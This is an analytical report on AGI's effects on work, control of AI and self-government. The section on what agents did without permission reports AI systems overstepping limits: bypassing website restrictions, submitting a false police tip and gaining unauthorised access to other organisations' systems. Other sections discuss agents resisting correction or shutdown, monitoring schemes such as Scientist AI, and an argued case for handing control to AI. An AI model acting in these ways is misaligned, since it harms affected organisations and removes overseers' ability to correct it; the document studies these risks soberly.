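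This evidence shows that workers in their early twenties may be the first to lose out from automation. They own fewer assets than almost any other adults, so they have less to gain than most from rising share prices while they look for a job. The evidence doesn't test what would happen if machines did all the work, because people still do most of it.

### Losing a job when everyone else has one

Work gives people more than money, and the best evidence is what happens when they lose their jobs. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had much more free time, but *Marienthal* (1933) reports that they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though borrowing had become free. Jahoda later argued that, besides income, a job provides daily structure, contact with people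 outside the family, shared purposes, status and regular activity.

*Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed German men over several years and found that losing a job made them much less satisfied with their lives. The lost income explained only a small part of this effect. If a government replaced all the lost wages, most of the harm would therefore remain.

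But these people lost their jobs in societies where adults are expected to have one. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy if their partner was also out of work or if unemployment was high in their region. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. They had no job before or after, but once they retired, nobody expected them to look for one.

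Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to meet the expectation that people work, and a society where nobody needed a job might not have that expectation. On this evidence, Mechanize's odd idea of lowering the retirement age to 18 would be kinder than paying people the same amount in unemployment benefit. It would help less during the transition, while some people had lost their jobs to AI and their neighbours had not.

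Lottery winners are another useful comparison because they get money without losing their jobs. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would earn about $1,000 a year less. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade. But most of these prizes were too small to support someone for life, so the studies can't show how people would do without work.

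Retirement is a closer comparison, since millions of people live for decades without a job and many enjoy it. In the German study, people who retired straight from a job were on average about as satisfied afterwards as before. However, Rohwedder and Willis (2010), in *Mental Retirement*, compared people in their early sixties across the United States and Europe and found that early retirement worsened their memory, though later studies have disagreed about this effect. Retired people also have a career to look back on, unlike people who have never worked.

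### Is it good to be unnecessary?

The philosopher John Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that we should welcome the end of work. He thinks most jobs are bad for people in ways that individual workers can't fix, because employers have too much power over them, pay is unfair and insecure, and work takes over even their free time. He worries that machines would also take over science and other important projects, which would leave people with less to achieve. He proposes a life built around games, in the broad sense of activities in which people accept unnecessary obstacles for the sake of overcoming them. Chess supports his proposal, since millions of people still love the game even though computers have beaten the best players for decades.

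In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)*, Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog (2016) argue that jobs give people four things they can't buy with their salary: excellence, community, social recognition, and the chance to contribute to society. They care about these goods at work partly because most people have to work for a living and so have little opportunity to find them elsewhere. That part of the argument would not apply in a society with a generous universal income.

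Games can provide excellence, community and some recognition, but it is harder to see how they could replace contribution. Restrepo's title refers to this loss. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

He is right about the economy, though people are also missed for other reasons. Parents, friends and volunteers contribute a lot without pay, and a father in hospital would miss his daughter's visits however well staffed the hospital was. Full automation would give people more time for this. It would still be a loss to a nurse or an engineer who has spent years becoming good at something that strangers need, and I doubt that joining a chess club would make up for it.

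Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI (Newsweek, 2026, *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*). In 2025 he said he had chosen his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. He also said that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

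John Paul II's encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981) holds that the value of work comes mainly from the person who does it, and only secondarily from what it produces. On this view, a machine that produces the same goods doesn't replace everything that was valuable about the job. But John Paul II counted almost any purposeful human activity as work, whether manual or intellectual. Someone who raises children or restores an old church while living on a universal income would still be working in his sense, so his account is a stronger objection to idleness than to the end of paid work.

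## Does aiming at AGI raise the risk of losing control of AI?

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Aiming at AGI makes this more likely, because a machine that can take over a varied job has to combine abilities that are much safer apart. Nobody knows how likely loss of control is, and the accidents so far have done little damage. Safety researchers fear automating AI research more than any other job, and AI companies have already automated part of it.

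### How control could fail

An AI system can go wrong without anyone intending harm. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe two ways it can end up with the wrong goal. In the first, goal misspecification, the instructions contain a loophole. Tax laws have loopholes too, and people who stand to save money work hard to find them. A more capable system considers more possibilities, so it is more likely to find a loophole.

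Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. Suppose developers train a scheduling agent in a simulated hospital, where the queue shrinks only when patients are treated, and reward it for getting patients treated. The agent could learn to shrink the queue instead. Nobody would notice until it was used in a real hospital, where it could also shrink the queue by cancelling appointments.

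Staff could normally correct either mistake by switching the agent off. But a system has to keep running to finish almost any task, and more money or computing power usually helps. Training that rewards finished tasks could therefore produce a capable planner that resists correction, even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence above 10%, but these are opinions about machines that don't exist yet. They appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which calls for careful investigation before anyone risks extreme harm of unknown likelihood. The principle is a good reason to ask whether a less risky kind of AI would be enough, but it doesn't settle the matter, since delay has drawbacks too.

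### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks that aiming at AGI does raise the risk. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. In his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of all three in one system. Most of the examples below come from his chapter *Engineering the future*.

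| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Expert model that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it | High | High | High |

To replace a radiologist, an AI system must read scans as well as she does, handle the rest of her job, and get through the day without being told what to do next. If it lacks any one of these three abilities, a person has to check the readings, talk to the patients or give the instructions, which means the system is assisting someone rather than replacing her.

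Replacing workers requires intelligence and generality only when their jobs are varied. Automatic telephone exchanges had hardly any of either, yet they replaced switchboard operators. Aguirre himself expects AI to displace many workers even if nobody builds AGI.

An AI system is harder to control if it combines autonomy with generality and intelligence. In 2012 a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program was highly autonomous, but it could only trade and couldn't anticipate attempts to stop it. A system that could also write software, run a business and anticipate its owners' reactions would be much harder to contain. Aguirre acknowledges that AI tools can be dangerous too, comparing them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

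He thinks people would lose surprisingly little without AGI, because human scientists with powerful tools could make most of the same discoveries. AlphaFold and the hurricane models are good evidence for this. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that if AGI can be made safe later, almost everyone will still get to enjoy it. The exceptions are people who die during the wait. About 60 million people die each year, but AGI would save only some of them, and the years needed for drug trials would limit how many it could save early on.

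Aguirre also wants numerical guarantees for any system that acts alone, such as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Aircraft engineers already work this way. In some cases, a computer could check a mathematical proof of a safety property, such as that an off switch always works. Such proofs are much easier to produce for a short program that surrounds a model than for the model itself, which nobody wrote line by line.

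He judged that tools would probably be manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Today's models are far more capable than that and can work alone for hours. Keeping the three properties apart would now mean restricting systems that companies already sell, as well as not building new ones.

### Scientist AI and comprehensive AI services

As an alternative to AGI, Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. A world model would propose theories that could explain the data and give each one a probability. An inference machine would then use the theories to answer questions.

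Suppose a researcher asks whether blocking a protein would slow scarring in the lungs. One theory has a probability of 60% and implies a 90% chance that blocking it would work. The only other theory has a probability of 40% and implies a 20% chance. The answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. The same calculations can identify the experiment that would best distinguish the two theories, and a person could then decide whether to run it.

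Developers would train the system only to explain its data, so nothing in its training would reward it for changing the world. A prediction can still change events, as when an election forecast affects who votes. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, so that making a prediction can't cause it to come true.

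Scientist AI could also check other systems' actions. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be very strict. If it were 1 in 10,000, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, each just under the limit, would still cause harm about once every ten days.

Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. This is attractive, but their paper is a research plan, and a real neural network would only approximate that solution. Somebody would still have to show that the approximation was good enough in situations unlike the network's training data.

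Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single AGI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Together the services would do everything an AGI could do, but each would have a limited task, budget and deadline. A hospital that needed new software might use one service to propose designs, several to look for faults and another to estimate costs. Its managers would then choose between the designs. If no suitable service existed, another service could build one. Drexler expected even AI research to work this way, with no single system in charge of improving itself.

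Anthropic's engineers already do something similar by having some agents review the work of others. But copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so ten reviewers may catch few more errors than one. A customer could also connect the services into a single system and give it a long-term goal. Drexler accepts that people may build dangerous agents anyway. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

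### Do tools turn into agents?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so even a very intelligent system could remain a tool.

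The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Gwern points out that people want to be at their destination, not to be given good directions. Having a person approve each step also slows everything down. If the person's part takes half the time of a decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed.

The limit is even tighter at Anthropic, where agents spent 80% of the time waiting for a person. Eliminating those waits would save 80% of the time at the model's current speed, whereas an infinitely fast model that still had to wait would save only 20%.

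A person working with an AI may eventually make the results worse too. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of computers. In the 1990s the human player's judgement helped a great deal, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents are better at learning. A system that chooses which data to study, or which experiment to run next, can learn more from the same effort than one that receives a fixed set of examples. An agent can also behave as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

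This argument covers several very different kinds of action. Gwern counts focusing on the most relevant part of an input as an action, and a model can do that without being able to send an email. The advantages for learning are therefore a good reason to let a system make choices within its own calculations, but a much weaker reason to let it act in the outside world.

Recent progress fits this distinction fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and links it to reasoning models. Developers train these models largely by trial and error, which is consistent with Gwern's argument. But much of that training uses mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark, so it doesn't require letting a model act freely on the internet.

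Training by trial and error may still make a model behave more like an agent than its developers intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a model to be effective tends to do this, and describes OpenAI models that took unexpected initiative in tests. *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, points out that a tool could also recommend becoming an agent, since the best plan a very capable system can offer may be to put that system in charge. The person who asked for the plan can refuse, but only if she reads it carefully and can do without the result.

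The economic argument is the stronger of Gwern's two, and the industry has since moved towards agents much as the essay predicted. But the argument depends on competitors being free to use agents. Many airliners can land themselves, yet regulators still require two pilots, so no airline can undercut the others by flying without them. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. A policy of building tools instead of agents therefore needs rules that apply to every company, because a company that adopted it alone would lose customers.

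### What agents have done without permission

AI agents have already taken actions that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or worked around restrictions on websites and software. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and said the cases it had found had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

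Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A model that can act on real websites doesn't have to be especially intelligent to cause this kind of trouble.

More serious incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability, for which companies and their testers switch off some of a model's usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other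 case as severe.

In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in a similar incident, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has investigated.

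This evidence doesn't prove that an AI system would resist losing control. In the four cases from the misconfigured tests, the models had false information about where they were, so they may have acted on a factual mistake rather than a bad goal. The incidents are better evidence that people can be slow to notice what agents do. One of the four happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. None of the incidents would have happened with a model that could only answer questions.

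### Why automating AI research is different

An AI company that automates AI research gets a better automated researcher, which can then help build an even better one, whereas a hospital that automates radiology just gets cheaper radiology. The AI company also doesn't have to wait for customers to reorganise their offices or for robots to become cheap. But AI researchers train and test the next model, so replacing them removes many of the people most likely to notice if something has gone wrong with it.

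The best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

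The evidence METR could publish is less certain than this suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though the 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers must therefore rely heavily on METR's judgement.

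If the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute half of all progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, it still contributes 0.5, so algorithms must contribute 1.5 to bring the total to 2. They must therefore improve three times as fast as before.

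Better algorithms require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work, so tripling it takes nine times as much work. Cotra first estimates four to nine times as much, because she allows for a smaller speed-up. She then raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

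That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The models are far better now, but they have mostly helped with research that people direct. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

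Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her own model, discoveries also get harder to make, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so at least one well-informed forecast was too low.

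Even without an intelligence explosion, faster research leaves less time for safety checks. If researchers get through ten days' work in a day, they do what used to be ten months of research during a month-long safety review. Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November the company said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

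OpenAI and Anthropic want to build an automated AI researcher, which needs a high degree of autonomy, generality and intelligence. On Aguirre's account, this means the companies are starting with one of the most dangerous jobs to automate. A company that only wanted to assist radiologists would have much less reason to build such a system.

### Could doing without AGI be more dangerous?

The main argument for building highly capable agents despite the risk of losing control is that somebody else will build them. An attacker who uses agents can work at machine speed, and defenders who have to approve each repair may be too slow. This is close to the companies' argument for leading the field, but it also applies to hospitals and power companies that aren't trying to lead it.

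Aguirre answers that governments should fund an Apollo-style programme for trustworthy AI, including tools that rewrite existing software so that a computer can verify its security. That would protect against many attacks, whoever launched them. But replacing the world's software would take years, and defenders may need capable agents in the meantime. The case for such agents is strongest when they have a narrow job, such as repairing one company's network, and it doesn't require a system that can replace most workers.

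Advanced AI could also help make AI safe. People may need AI's help to check systems that produce more work than anyone can read, and an automated researcher could test safety methods as well as ways to improve performance. Bengio and colleagues also want AI to help with safety, but they would use Scientist AI for this. Whether automated research makes AI safer depends partly on how much of it companies devote to safety. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

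Avoiding AGI would do little about deliberate misuse. The specialised drug-design model that generated thousands of poisonous molecules did what its users asked. A tool that always follows instructions can be more useful to a criminal than a team of chemists, who may refuse or call the police. Aguirre accepts this, and wants strict limits on which powerful models companies may release for anyone to download and modify. Those limits would be necessary even if nobody built AGI.

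METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, though METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is reassuring about using current models, but it is weaker evidence about their successors, especially if Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before.

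## Would people still govern themselves if their work were not needed?

People could lose power over their own societies even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Governments and companies depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and carry out orders, which gives people power because they can refuse. If governments and companies no longer needed people for this, people would have to rely on votes, laws and property to protect them. Some people who work in AI expect a deliberate handover, in which people give AI systems lasting authority over important decisions. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta said in November 2026 that they opposed this, but critics doubt that any of these companies has a plan for avoiding it.

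### Why it helps to be needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work to function. AI that replaces labour would remove that need, and the paper argues that votes and purchases would then lose much of their influence too.

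"Gradual Disempowerment" applies this argument to the economy, the state and culture. Firms have to attract workers, and they make what people with wages want to buy. If wages disappeared, firms would make more of what the owners of machines wanted. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. In culture, an idea that ruins the lives of the people who hold it tends to die out, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading it however badly it affected people.

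These losses would reinforce each other. Companies that earned most of their money from machines could lobby for laws that suited them, and a government afraid of falling behind another country would have a reason to agree. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each manager or minister who replaces a person with a cheaper and better machine may be making a sensible decision.

One power people could lose is the ability to pressure a government by striking. In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, a general strike reduces output by exactly the workers' share of income. Once that share had fallen to 1%, a government could easily wait for the strikers to give up.

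Rulers also need people to enforce their orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a leader with loyal AI systems would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Preventing AI from misbehaving wouldn't remove this risk, because the systems would be obeying orders.

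However, being needed isn't enough to give people power. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, who could neither vote nor leave. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post, questions whether civilisation was organised around human flourishing even before AI. If it wasn't, being needed has protected people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and people have less to lose if their work is no longer needed.

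Self-government seems to depend on whether people can withhold their cooperation. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave more people the vote mainly to avoid revolution. Revolution is much less of a threat to a government that doesn't need the rebels' work and has machines to police them.

### The intelligence curse

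Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a society with AGI to a country that depends on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from a few oilfields doesn't need educated and prosperous taxpayers as much, so it has less reason to pay for schools or listen to complaints. Drago and Laine argue that AGI would put governments and companies in this position, because they would earn more by investing in machines than in people.

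They expect companies to start by hiring fewer junior staff, then replace more senior people as AI improves. Hiring of junior staff has fallen at Anthropic, as has hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI generally. This is consistent with the first step, but it doesn't show that senior staff will be next or that governments will lose interest in their citizens.

Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods, some since before they had found oil. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic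 as they relied more on natural resources.

Venezuela became repressive, but its history only partly fits the theory. For four decades after 1958, it held competitive elections while relying largely on oil income. In December 2002, staff at the state oil company joined a national strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. Oil production collapsed, but Chávez stayed in power and dismissed about 18,000 of the company's employees. When oil prices rose, he spent the money on popular social programmes while weakening the courts and hostile broadcasters.

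His government also circulated a list of people who had signed a petition to remove him. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) found that the signers' earnings then fell by about 5%. Oil money evidently helped Chávez govern without his opponents' cooperation. But it can't explain the forty years of democracy before him, and repression got much worse under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, after oil prices collapsed.

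Norway found its first large oilfield in 1969, more than fifty years after all adults gained the vote. The state taxes oil profits at 78%, invests the money abroad through a public fund, and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund each year. Norway has remained one of the world's most democratic countries, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives.

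But most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay high taxes, so their government still needs them. Norway is therefore good evidence that easy money doesn't always corrupt a state, but much weaker evidence about how a state would behave if it needed nobody's work. No oil state has reached that point, and even Chávez had to find people to run Venezuela's oilfields.

Drago and Laine think the curse can be avoided. They want to defend against AI catastrophes with technical measures that don't require concentrating power, build AI that makes people more productive and that they control themselves, and strengthen democratic institutions.

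### Can people keep their rights without working?

Many individuals already have rights and a say in government without being useful to the economy. Pensioners live largely on what other people produce, yet they are politically powerful in most rich democracies. Severely disabled people have gained legal protections over the past fifty years, though many of them can't work.

But these people live among workers who have reasons to protect them. Most workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old, and any of them could become disabled. Parents can vote to protect their children, who can't vote themselves. If nobody worked, people without property would have no allies with economic power, unless the owners of the machines were willing to help.

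Pensioners can also vote, and so could everyone else in an automated economy. A government that no longer needed workers would still have to win elections, and nearly all voters would want a generous share of what the machines produced. This is the best reply to Drago and Laine, at least in well-established democracies, but it assumes that whoever controls the machines will accept election results.

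AI could make laws harder to break. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Unlike officials, such agents wouldn't take bribes or worry about their families. But anyone able to retrain them could remove this protection all at once, so it would be dangerous to leave that power with one company or government office.

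Another reply is that people could own the machines. Sharing the income from AI would prevent poverty, but *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, a critical blog post, objects that OpenAI's idea of a public wealth fund would share the gains from AI without sharing control of it. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote, so a public fund could own a large part of the company, collect its dividends and still be unable to change what it builds. People would have more independence if they ran AI on their own computers, but that AI would also be harder to keep away from criminals.

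Each of these replies has some merit, and together they suggest that a country like Norway is unlikely to lose self-government suddenly. They are strongest if people secure their votes, laws and property rights while employers still need their work.

### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

In gradual disempowerment, people lose control without anyone deciding that they should. In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry began arguing in public about whether to give up control on purpose.

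In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, said the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He called this the "silent consensus" and said people in the industry share the intuition that this future is inevitable, not that it is good. He told the audience that he despises the idea.

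His main evidence was the labour market. He argued that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the silent consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than we have. That is a fair criticism of their timing, but they could still be right that unemployment will rise. Ball accepted that he could be wrong too. He said that if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go.

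In *Handing over humanity*, the science writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation from her first three weeks in San Francisco. A man who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that humanity's permanent disempowerment was "not my preferred outcome", but that he couldn't see any other option after superintelligence and that it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo found it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to be disempowered.

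A week later OpenAI published a version of Ball's lecture. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) notes that the views are not necessarily his employer's. But OpenAI's *Introducing AI futures* gives a similar principle for the company's own work, that human institutions should "retain primacy in the direction of world affairs". Altman told a New York Times conference in November that a gradual handover of society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

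On 25 November Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic expected to give superintelligent systems some authority, and often thought this was right. Mills based the report on unnamed sources, but also cited public remarks by Amodei. In February Amodei told the New York Times that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In his 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

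Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He also said that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (凤凰网, 2026).

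Amodei distinguished governing a society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He was willing to automate many tasks, but wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors. He thought companies might need to slow or stop some uses that threatened jobs, and that people may want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better.

That distinction explains some of Amodei's earlier remarks. Letting AI drive because it has fewer accidents doesn't give it political power, but letting it decide how to distribute a society's resources does, which Amodei had imagined as only one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

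The distinction also doesn't address gradual disempowerment. A country could forbid AI to govern and still let it do the work of its farmers, tax inspectors and soldiers. Each of these jobs is a task in Amodei's sense, but a government depends on its people in large part because it needs them to do such work.

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) criticised Amodei's position in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build AGI at all, and that no public has voted for a technology designed to replace its labour. This is a stricter standard than democracies usually apply to inventions, but few inventors say that their invention might kill everyone. Lovely also quotes Amodei as saying in February that legislatures were too slow to be given a say yet in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its values.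 In September Amodei was open to joint oversight by several democratic governments, but said it would take years.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo, which is one writer's impression rather than a survey result, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Amodei's denial matches his consistent public statements. Jan Leike, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, has also rejected the idea of a handover.

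### What the companies gain from the argument

AI companies have commercial reasons to criticise their rivals for wanting machines to rule. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was widely seen as the leader in AI, so it could lose customers and political support if it gained that reputation. Mowshowitz suspects that the Axios report's attribution to "top AI executives" largely disguised a claim that OpenAI often promotes. Mills reports that some AI leaders also fear that talk of giving up control will add to a public backlash against the whole industry.

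Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they praise human control while selling products that automate as much as his. The accusation is also self-serving, since it makes Anthropic look no worse than its competitors, but it is largely true. OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher, and Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code by September. Wang has said it is hard to imagine people controlling unrestrained self-improvement. That is a reason for Meta to accept limits on it, but it doesn't show that Meta has done so.

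Employees' views don't divide neatly by company either. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon said it was easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations keep giving more of themselves to AI because those that do so succeed. Elon Musk has gone further than anyone at Anthropic is reported to have. According to Teslo, he compares humanity to a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer, and would consider it a great success if superintelligence then spread to the stars.

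The companies' statements about control therefore matter less than which decisions they would refuse to automate even after a competitor had automated them. In the statements made in November, no company named a decision that it would lose much money by refusing to automate.

### Inevitable, good or least bad?

People who talk about a handover often mix up three claims: that it is inevitable, that it would be good, and that every alternative is worse. Someone can believe any of these without the others. Ball argues against the first, and told Axios that some people who accept it think the outcome is good, while others don't. The man Teslo quoted thought a handover was inevitable and better than extinction, but he didn't want it.

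In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that handing control to AI would be good, because AI could be more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to deal with a world it was changing rapidly. He would hand over only to systems that had proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and that would revise their values when they met a better argument. He would also require strong evidence that they weren't scheming.

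He answers the charge that this would disenfranchise people by comparing it to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to politicians. But voters can remove a politician who disappoints them. If they could also remove the AI, they would have appointed an adviser or an official, which is much less than handing over power. Otherwise, their only protection would be the AI's good character.

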